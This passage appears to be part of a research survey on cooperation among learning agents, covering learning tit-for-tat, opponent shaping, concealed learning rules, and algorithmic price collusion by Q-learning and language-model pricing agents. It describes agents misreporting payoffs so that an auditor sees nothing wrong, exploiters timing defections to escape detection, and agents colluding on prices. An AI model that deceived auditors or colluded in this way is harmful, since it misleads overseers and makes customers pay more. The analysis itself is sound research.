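These results require each agent to see the other's payoffs as well as its actions. If agents see only the actions, an efficient learning equilibrium does not always exist, although Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) found that one does when the players have identical interests. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) write that a learner needs some protection against low payoffs, but that this protection must not stop it from compromising. They knew of no earlier algorithm that combined security, coordination and cooperation when the other players' payoffs were hidden.

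*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) extends learning equilibrium to games in which the situation changes as the agents act. Its algorithm converges to tit-for-tat behaviour and cooperates with copies of itself. The paper proves that the algorithm is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games, where each player's payoffs mirror the other's.

### Misreporting payoffs to an honest rule

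Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied learners that see only their own actions and payoffs. In a broad class of games, such learners can reach the outcome with the highest total payoff if they all use the right algorithm. But Shah and Marden proved that no such algorithm can reach that outcome in every game in the class and also remove every player's incentive to switch to another algorithm.

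Their proof uses a player who keeps the agreed algorithm but feeds it false payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, the true payoffs are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0:

| Outcome | Cheat's true payoff | Payoff fed to its algorithm | Other player's payoff | Total the algorithms maximize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Only the cheat cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
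| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Honest inputs lead the algorithms to mutual cooperation, but the false ones lead them to an outcome where the cheat defects while the other player cooperates, which raises the cheat's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. The other player cannot detect this, because the cheat behaves exactly like an honest player in a different game. An auditor who checked only the learning algorithm would also find nothing wrong.

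A single parameter can determine whether two learning agents cooperate. In one algorithm that Shah and Marden examine, a parameter b sets how reluctant a player is to settle for a low payoff. When both players set b to 0.5, they end up cooperating. If one player raises b to 1, its payoff counts double, and it ends up defecting while the other cooperates. Another parameter, which controls how rarely satisfied players experiment, doesn't affect the final outcome within the permitted range. A useful disclosure would therefore have to include b but could omit the other parameter.

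### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, built a learner that checks its co-player's learning from behavior alone. Learning tit-for-tat, or L-TFT, cooperates as long as the co-player appears to follow a cooperative learning procedure, and punishes it otherwise. An L-TFT agent maintains four things:

- a cooperative policy, which it trains on the sum of both players' rewards
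- a punishment policy, which it trains to make the co-player's reward as low as possible
- an estimate of the co-player's policy that assumes cooperative learning
- an estimate that makes no such assumption and simply fits the co-player's actions

After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent compares how well the two estimates explain the co-player's recent actions. It repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the data to see how much the result depends on chance. A threshold q sets the share of resamples that must favour the estimate without the assumption before the agent punishes, which is about 95 percent at q = 0.95 and slightly more than half at q = 0.55. A punishment lasts one episode, and the agent announces it so that the co-player does not mistake it for a defection.

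Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both the IPD and the Coin Game. L-TFT successfully punished a selfish learner but earned little itself. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that knew q and ran the same test on its own behavior, so that it could defect whenever the test wouldn't detect the defection. In the long run, this exploiter also cooperated with L-TFT.

Exploitation had more effect over shorter periods. The table shows some of the average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the IPD, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2.

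| L-TFT's threshold | Co-player | L-TFT earns | Co-player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | L-TFT with 0.95 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 0.55 | L-TFT with 0.55 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| 0.95 | Exploiter that expects 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
| 0.55 | Exploiter that expects 0.55 | −1.03 | −1.41 |
| 0.55 | Exploiter that expects 0.95 | −0.91 | −1.81 |

A tolerant test works well between cooperators but lets an informed exploiter gain a little, while a strict test deters exploiters but also makes two honest agents punish each other by mistake. An exploiter that expects a tolerant test and faces a strict one does very badly, which seems like a reason to keep the threshold secret.

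The full set of payoffs gives an estimate of what that secrecy is worth. If the designer publishes a threshold of 0.95, the other side's best reply is the exploiter, and the designer's agent earns −1.41. If the designer publishes 0.55, the other side does best with its own L-TFT agent, and the designer's agent earns −1.28. If both sides choose in secret, Clifton and Riché calculate that the designer should use 0.95 with probability 0.88 and 0.55 with probability 0.12, for an average of −1.23. Secrecy therefore earns the designer about 0.05 more per round than publishing the best threshold, which is less than the standard errors of up to 0.1. Given enough time, every pairing in the study reached mutual cooperation, so the advantage would disappear in long games.

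L-TFT does need some facts about its co-player. Clifton and Riché assume that the agents know each other's rewards, which they call perhaps their most restrictive assumption. They also assume that a cooperative co-player uses one particular learning method with one standard way of exploring. The agent estimates how much the co-player explores at the start, but not which method it uses. It could therefore punish a cooperative agent that conceals a different learning method. In the Coin Game, several equally short paths lead to the same coin, so Clifton and Riché had to adjust the test to keep the agent from treating a co-player as a defector for taking a different path.

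### Checking a claim about a learning rule

If agents could verify each other's rules directly, they would not need to infer them from noisy behaviour. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché from June 2020, analyses this case. It assumes that each agent can check whether every action of its co-player came from the agreed learning rule. An agent cooperates in each block of time if its co-player followed the rule throughout the previous block. Otherwise, it punishes the co-player for one block and then gives it another chance.

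Clifton and Riché proved that such rules can form a learning equilibrium in which the agents learn a policy that is at least locally best for their joint welfare. Their proof assumes that the agents can learn the cooperative and punishment policies accurately enough, and that no action has permanent consequences. They consider the second assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important weakness of the approach.

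An agent's deployer could back up a claim about its rule in several ways:

- A shared host runs both agents, as in Tennenholtz's setting, so that the code others read is also the code that acts. The host could compare the programs and report only whether they match, without showing either side the other's code.
- A trusted auditor inspects the rule in private and certifies particular properties, such as low swap regret. The auditor would have to confirm that the certified version is the one in use, and that the rewards it receives are genuine.
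- Co-players get a copy to run. This is convincing evidence about behaviour, but it also lets a shaper practise.
- Co-players test the claim during play, as L-TFT does. The deployer doesn't have to open anything for inspection, but the test takes time and can raise false alarms.

A deployer may hesitate to be the first to disclose anything, because if only one side opens its agent to inspection, only that side takes a risk. Making disclosure conditional would help, so that each side's information becomes available only if the other side's does. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* argues that being able to share private information and make commitments can lead to more efficient equilibria, and that computer systems could be much better than people at making their inner workings understandable.

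An agent may also want to inform some co-players and not others. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained agents for games with secret roles, such as Avalon, where players must work out who is on their side. The agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and learns how its actions will change those beliefs. Depending on the rewards, it can make its role easier or harder to recognize. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, with the largest gains in games that mixed allies and adversaries. The agents disclosed roles through their actions but did not disclose learning rules. Allies and adversaries may also observe the same actions, which limits how much an agent can tell one group without telling the other, unless it has a private channel.

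### Publishing limits instead of the rule

A co-player deciding whether to cooperate mainly needs to know how the agent will respond to it, so a designer may be able to publish limits on the response and keep the learning rule secret. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, suppose the designer guarantees that the agent will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.9 after the co-player cooperates and at most 0.1 after the co-player defects. The agent can learn in any way within these limits.

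Let x be the share of rounds in which the co-player cooperates. In the long run, the agent then cooperates in at least 0.9x and at most 0.1 + 0.9x of the rounds. This puts bounds on both average payoffs, however the agent learns and however the co-player tries to steer it:

- the co-player earns between 0.8x and 0.2 + 0.8x
- the agent earns at least 1.1x − 0.1

A co-player that always cooperates earns at least 0.8. To earn more than 0.8, any co-player has to cooperate in more than 75 percent of the rounds, and the agent then earns more than 0.72. The co-player can never average more than 1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so it cannot gain from extortion. If it always defects anyway, the agent loses at most 0.1 per round.

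These limits are also easier to verify than a learning rule. An auditor would only have to check the code that keeps the final probabilities within bounds, and a co-player could watch for violations during play. The deployer would not have to reveal the learning rate, the update rule or even the agent's rewards, because the guarantee doesn't depend on them.

Narrower limits would protect the agent better but leave it less room to learn. The calculation also relies on the game having one clearly cooperative action. In a larger game, the deployers would first have to agree on what counts as cooperation. L-TFT defines it by the sum of the players' rewards, so the players must know those rewards.

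## Would widespread concealment push populations toward defection?

If agents that conceal their learning rules earn more than agents that reveal them, designers will copy the concealment and it will spread, even if every designer would prefer that no agent concealed its rule. No known study has followed a population in which the two types compete, but a simple population game shows which payoffs would determine the outcome.

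### The game and its four payoffs

Suppose that agents meet in random pairs for a long IPD, and that designers gradually switch to whichever type is earning more. Write L for a legible agent and H for one with a hidden rule, with the agent's own type first:

- LL is what a legible agent earns against another legible agent
- LH is what a legible agent earns against a concealed one
- HL is what a concealed agent earns against a legible one
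- HH is what a concealed agent earns against another concealed agent

If a share x of the population is legible, the average payoffs are

legible: x · LL + (1 − x) · LH
concealed: x · HL + (1 − x) · HH

In the replicator equation, the standard model of such populations, x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) × (legible average − concealed average). Two comparisons therefore determine how the population changes.

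| | LH is above HH | LH is below HH |
|---|---|---|
| HL is below LL | Legibility takes over | Whichever type starts out common enough takes over |
| HL is above LL | Both types persist | Concealment takes over |

In the two cases without an outright winner, the dividing line or resting point is at

x* = (LH − HH) / ((LH − HH) + (HL − LL))

Once concealment has taken over, everyone earns HH, so the population ends in defection only if concealed agents also defect against each other.

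The payoffs used below come from experiments that compared learning algorithms, not levels of disclosure, so the results illustrate how the game works rather than forecast outcomes.

### When being shaped is better than being left alone

Suppose every agent uses LOLA but can shape a partner only if it can read the partner's learning rule. When the partner hides its rule, the agent has no learning rate to use in the shaping term, so it sets the rate to zero and behaves like a naive learner. Two agents with readable rules then play like a LOLA pair, and two agents with hidden rules play like a naive pair. In a mixed pair, the agent with the hidden rule shapes the other, which cannot shape it back.

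Foerster and colleagues tested pairings that provide all four payoffs. On a scale where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2, LL is −1.04, HL is −1.28, LH is −1.54 and HH is −1.99.

A concealed agent outscores its legible partner, but it would score 0.24 higher with the same partner if it were legible too. With a concealed partner, an agent scores 0.45 higher if it is legible, because LOLA pushes the agents it shapes towards cooperation. Legible agents therefore take over the population from any starting mix of legible and concealed agents.

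A type does not need to outscore its partners to spread. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' IPD tournament, DUOS had the highest average score although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

The favourable result depends on LOLA exploiting other learners only mildly. M-FOS took far more from a naive learner than LOLA did, and left it worse off than mutual defection would have. If agents could shape legible partners that effectively, concealment would take over and the population would end up defecting.

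### When the concealed agent takes nearly everything

DUOS gives a similarly harsh example. In the last of 50 matches against a naive learner, DUOS averaged 4.39 per round on the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale, while the learner earned about 0.56. The learner's score is calculated from the two cooperation rates, 0.929 for the learner and 0.164 for DUOS. The players' payoffs differ only when exactly one defects, and then by 5, so their averages differ by 5 × (0.929 − 0.164) ≈ 3.83.

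Suppose the naive learner represents a legible agent and DUOS a concealed one, and that two legible agents cooperate fully and earn 3 each. The outcome then depends on what two concealed agents do when they meet.

| Source of the payoffs | LL | HL | LH | HH | Which type takes over | How the population ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA pairings | −1.04 | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 | Legible | Cooperating |
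| DUOS, if concealed pairs defect | 3 | 4.39 | 0.56 | 1 | Concealed | Defecting |
| DUOS, with its own self-play | 3 | 4.39 | 0.56 | About 3 | Concealed | Cooperating |

In the middle row, choosing whether to conceal is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by concealing, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone conceals than if no one does. The same holds for the averages over all 50 matches, 3.96 and 0.90.

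The bottom row uses DUOS's near-complete cooperation with copies of itself. Concealment spreads just as easily, but almost nothing is lost. A population of concealed DUOS agents also looks hard to displace. DUOS agents earned 2.93 with each other, and none of the eight other methods in the tournament earned as much against them, so none could have spread in such a population. An exploiter trained specifically against DUOS agents might do better.

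Sharing credit between copies during training may have helped DUOS agents cooperate. Rival designers would not share payoffs this way, so HH for their agents could be anywhere between 1 and 3.

### What the naive learner leaves out

The stand-in also biases the comparison against legibility. Anyone can predict a naive learner, but DUOS never uses its partner's rule, so it would have taken just as much from a naive learner whose rule was secret. The 4.39 therefore measures a skilled shaper's advantage over an unskilled learner and is little evidence of the value of secrecy. When two naive learners play each other, they usually end up earning about 1, not 3, so replacing a population of them with DUOS agents would increase cooperation.

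A better stand-in would be an agent that is legible but also takes its co-player's learning into account. The LOLA version in the tournament comes closer, since it follows a published rule and shapes its partner. DUOS earned 2.58 against it and LOLA earned 2.76. If these are HL and LH, every outcome in the game is possible, depending on how well each type does with its own kind:

| Two legible agents each earn | Two concealed agents each earn | Outcome |
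|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Legibility takes over |
| 3 | 2.93 | Legibility takes over if it starts above about 29 percent, otherwise concealment does |
| 1.8 | 1 | Both persist, with about 70 percent legible |
| 1.8 | 2.93 | Concealment takes over, and cooperation increases |

Pairs of these LOLA agents earned roughly 1.8 in the tournament, an estimate based on normalized scores that assumes the lowest-scoring pairs were close to full defection. This is well below 3, so even the legible agents are not guaranteed to cooperate with each other.

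Based on these comparisons, secrecy itself matters less than two conditions: concealment spreads if legible agents are easy to exploit, and it destroys cooperation if concealed agents cannot cooperate with each other. A designer can make a legible agent harder to exploit, for example with the published limits on its responses described earlier.

### What evolution favours when types are visible

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, with preferences in place of learning rules. In the indirect evolutionary approach, each individual chooses whatever its own preferences favour, but its reproductive success depends on material payoffs. Someone who dislikes cheating may give up a material gain in one encounter and still do better overall if others treat such people well. The general model in *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference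 and lets players observe an opponent's preferences with probability p. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extended it to players from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers.

A population is stable in these models if a small group of newcomers with different preferences cannot displace the incumbents or shift their behaviour much. The results depend on what players can see:

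- If players always see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient. In the two-population version, this means that no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- If players never see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

The efficiency result follows from what economists call the secret handshake. Suppose everyone in a population defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and newcomers arrive who can recognize each other. The newcomers defect against the incumbents and cooperate among themselves. They do no worse than the incumbents when the two groups meet and better when they meet each other, so they earn more on average and the all-defect population is not stable.

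When preferences are hidden, newcomers to a population of defectors cannot tell who else will cooperate. If they cooperate with everyone, the defectors exploit them. In a population that cooperates in a one-round game, a newcomer that always defects earns more than the cooperators, and nobody can single it out for punishment. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. Tu and Juang's results imply that this equilibrium is stable when preferences are completely unobservable.

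Read directly as a claim about learning rules, this would be bad news for concealment. But the intermediate cases weaken it.

### A small chance of being recognized

Tu and Juang give an example with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in which everyone defects at first. Newcomers enter both populations. Each observes its partner's type with probability p, independently of whether the partner observes it. A newcomer cooperates only when it sees that it has met another newcomer. When two newcomers meet, there are three possibilities:

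1. Both recognize each other, with probability p², and each earns 2.
2. Only one recognizes the other, with probability 2p(1 − p). The one that cooperates earns 0 and the other earns 3, so each expects 1.5 from such meetings.
3. Neither recognizes the other, with probability (1 − p)², and each earns 1.

Newcomers earn an average of 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + p. Incumbents earn 1, so newcomers have an advantage whenever the chance of recognition, p, is above zero, and this is enough to destabilize universal defection.

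The advantage may be very small. If newcomers make up 1 percent of each population and p is 10 percent, they earn 1.001 on average. In a finite population, chance could easily outweigh this advantage.

The example also depends on its payoffs. When a newcomer cooperates with another newcomer that fails to recognize it, the cooperator loses 1 and the partner gains 2, so newcomers profit on average even from one-sided recognition. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, the cooperator loses 3 and the partner gains 2. The same handshake then earns newcomers an average of 3 − p + 2p² with each other, which exceeds the incumbents' 3 only if p is above one half.

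Cooperation can be unstable even when defection is too. Tu and Juang conclude that in their example, no outcome in which each side always plays a single action is stable when preferences are almost unobservable. This includes mutual cooperation, which is unstable because it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

A little concealment can also preserve bad outcomes. In another of their examples, two players must coordinate on one of two options. One option gives each of them 5, and the other gives 5 to the first player and 10 to the second. The worse option is unstable under perfect observability but can be stable for any p below 1. The first player gains nothing from switching to the better option and risks a failure to coordinate whenever recognition fails, so it has no reason to help switch.

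How much an observation reveals may matter more than how often it occurs. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if each signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, however frequent the signals are. (In a strict equilibrium, any player who alone changes strategy does worse.) An occasional audit that fully reveals an agent's preferences could therefore destabilize defection even when frequent but nearly uninformative signals would not.

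### Declining to disclose is itself visible

In the preference models, a player that doesn't see its partner's type cannot tell what kind of partner it has. With learning rules, a co-player can usually see whether an agent has disclosed its rule, even if it cannot see what a concealed rule is. Legible agents can therefore cooperate with agents that disclose their rules and defect against the rest, without needing a secret handshake.

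This would change the middle row of the earlier table, where concealed pairs defect. If legible agents always defected against concealed ones, both would earn 1 in mixed pairs instead of 0.56 and 4.39. Concealed agents would then earn 1 against everyone, while legible agents would earn 3 from each other, so legible agents would take over the population from any starting share above zero.

If concealed pairs cooperate, legible agents have less reason to refuse cooperation with concealed agents. A legible agent that refuses earns 1 from each concealed agent, while concealed agents earn about 3 from each other. Legibility would then take over only if at least about half the population started out legible; otherwise concealment would take over. Until one type took over, every mixed pair would miss out on the gains from cooperation.

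Agents might also avoid each other instead of defecting. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it accounts for how preferences affect who is matched with whom. The population game shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. With the payoffs from the middle row:

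- if r is below about 0.18, concealment takes over
- if r is between about 0.18 and 0.41, both types persist
- if r is above about 0.41, legibility takes over

To survive, legible agents must meet each other more often than they would by chance, though not necessarily in most of their encounters. That may be easy in an online market where agents can search for partners, but two cars arriving at the same junction cannot choose whom they meet.

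### Preferences are only part of a learning rule

Three differences limit what the preference results can establish about concealed learning.

Two agents can want the same thing but learn very differently, as LOLA agents and naive learners do, because a learning rule also determines how an agent searches for something better. The preference models leave out this learning process. Tu and Juang assume that preferences evolve infinitely more slowly than players learn, so players have always reached equilibrium by the time selection acts.

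Shaping happens before equilibrium, while the other agent is still changing. An agent with a concealed rule and ordinary preferences could still be exploitable during that period, and the theory provides no way to measure this.

The most important difference is that Tu and Juang treat each match as independent, so players do not consider how their present behaviour affects an opponent's later behaviour. Players in an endless IPD do consider this. Mutual tit-for-tat is one of that game's many Nash equilibria, so requiring stable outcomes to be Nash equilibria no longer rules out cooperation.

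Hidden types make defection the only possible stable outcome in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but they leave the outcome open in the repeated one. Tit-for-tat doesn't guarantee cooperation there, because it is not a strict equilibrium. A player that always cooperates does just as well against it, so unconditional cooperators can drift into a tit-for-tat population, and defectors can then exploit them.

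### Letting learning rules compete

A more direct approach is to let the learning rules themselves evolve. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) did this with two rules in repeated games between players with memory-one strategies. Under both rules, a player occasionally considers a slightly altered version of its strategy and works out what would happen if it used that version against the co-player's current strategy. The rules differ in which changes they accept.

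- A selfish learner accepts a change only if it raises the learner's own payoff.
- A fairness-minded learner sometimes accepts a change only if it raises the two players' total payoff, and at other times only if it narrows the gap between them. The wider the gap already is, the more often fairness is the test.

McAvoy and colleagues call the second rule fairness-mediated team learning. They began with a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 and ran 100,000 pairs of learners from random starting strategies, stopping each run when neither player had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of runs, and most of the other runs ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fairness-minded and the other selfish, most runs ended in cooperation.

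Runs that started with both players always defecting show how this happens. Their payoffs are equal but low, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total payoff and begins to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But as it starts to cooperate more often after the co-player cooperates than after the co-player defects, the selfish learner can also raise its own payoff by cooperating. Two selfish learners that started this way never moved away from mutual defection, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost.

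The fairness-minded learner thus becomes responsive before its co-player has given it any selfish reason to. LOLA overcomes the same obstacle by estimating how its co-player learns, but the fairness-minded learner does so by pursuing a different objective, without knowing the co-player's learning rule.

Both parts of that objective are necessary. Players that optimized only for the total payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish learners exploited them. Players that optimized only for fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs. Players that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as purely selfish ones.

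Fairness also gives some protection against extortion. Each of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies holds the two players' gains over mutual defection in a fixed, unequal ratio, so their payoffs are equal only when neither gains anything. A learner that tries to close the gap between the payoffs will therefore resist full cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues found this in simulations, and saw similar behaviour when they re-analysed an experiment with people. Against a generous program, participants' cooperation rose from about 31 percent in the first three rounds to 85 percent in the last three. Against an extortionate program, it ended at 33 percent, although cooperating would have earned participants the most money in both cases. But people resist extortion less when they know they are playing a computer, so human fairness may do little to deter extortion by agents that people recognize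 as programs.

### How quickly designers judge a rule

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete in a population. Players used their rule for a set number of learning steps, and rules that had earned more by then became more common. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the number of steps decided which rule survived:

| Learning steps before selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
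| Between about 20 and 60 | Whichever rule starts out common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 | Fairness-minded learning takes over |

When learning had time to finish, fairness-minded learners took over even if they started as one in a thousand of the population. A designer who compares learning rules after a brief trial would tend to pick the selfish one instead, because a fairness-minded learner lowers its own score when it starts to cooperate, and the trial ends before its co-player has learned to cooperate in return.

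The same pattern appeared in the other prisoner's dilemmas studied and in the stag hunt. Selfish learning could survive over long horizons in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff, though they may divide it unfairly. Selection in the model depends only on average payoffs, so an unfair division does not make a learning rule less likely to survive.

This result is more encouraging than that of Couto and colleagues, who let noise evolve and found that learners in most prisoner's dilemmas became more precise and defected. Their main model did not include repeated interaction, which would have let players reward cooperation.

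In McAvoy and colleagues' model, neither learning rule requires knowledge of the other learner's rule, so cooperation can spread through a population in which every rule is concealed. But a fairness-minded learner needs to know the co-player's payoffs to calculate the sum of their payoffs and the difference between them, and both learners can evaluate a new strategy against the co-player's current one. Concealing payoffs or strategies could therefore harm cooperation more in this model than concealing learning rules.

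The competition included only two rules, and neither deliberately shapes its co-player. It is an open question whether fairness-minded learners could resist an exploiter as capable as DUOS or M-FOS. An exploiter that kept the payoffs close during learning and then exploited its partner at the end would at least avoid triggering the fairness test until late.

### When cooperation is unwelcome

Defection has been the bad outcome so far, but a game can also affect people who aren't playing it. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 4 dollars per unit, and each charges either 10 or 8 dollars. Ten customers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

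| | The other shop charges 10 | The other shop charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A shop that charges 10 earns | 30 | 0 |
| A shop that charges 8 earns | 40 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. The shops together earn 20 dollars more when both cooperate than when both defect, and customers pay the whole difference. Findings that cooperation is efficient are based only on the players' payoffs. A learner that aims for fairness by raising the shops' total earnings and splitting them evenly would be very good at colluding.

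Simple learning algorithms can arrive at collusive prices without instructions to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also charged more than the competitive price, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much they charged.

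Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. Higher margins alone do not prove that the software had learned to retaliate, but the pattern is what collusion would produce.

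Concealing learning rules from competitors would not reliably prevent pricing algorithms from colluding. The Q-learning algorithms observed each other's prices, not each other's rules, and a rival's response to a price cut was enough to teach them that cutting prices did not pay. As in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, visible responses to each other's actions sustained cooperation.

Disclosure could make collusion easier for agents that need to read each other's rules to shape each other. If pricing agents worked like the LOLA agents in the population game, legible sellers would learn to keep prices high while concealed sellers undercut each other, so sellers would have an incentive to be legible. A rule requiring companies to publish their pricing algorithms could then hurt the customers it was meant to protect. Disclosing an algorithm only to a competition authority would avoid this problem.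 The authority could run the algorithm in a test market, cut a rival's price, and see whether the algorithm retaliates, without giving the real rivals anything new to learn from.
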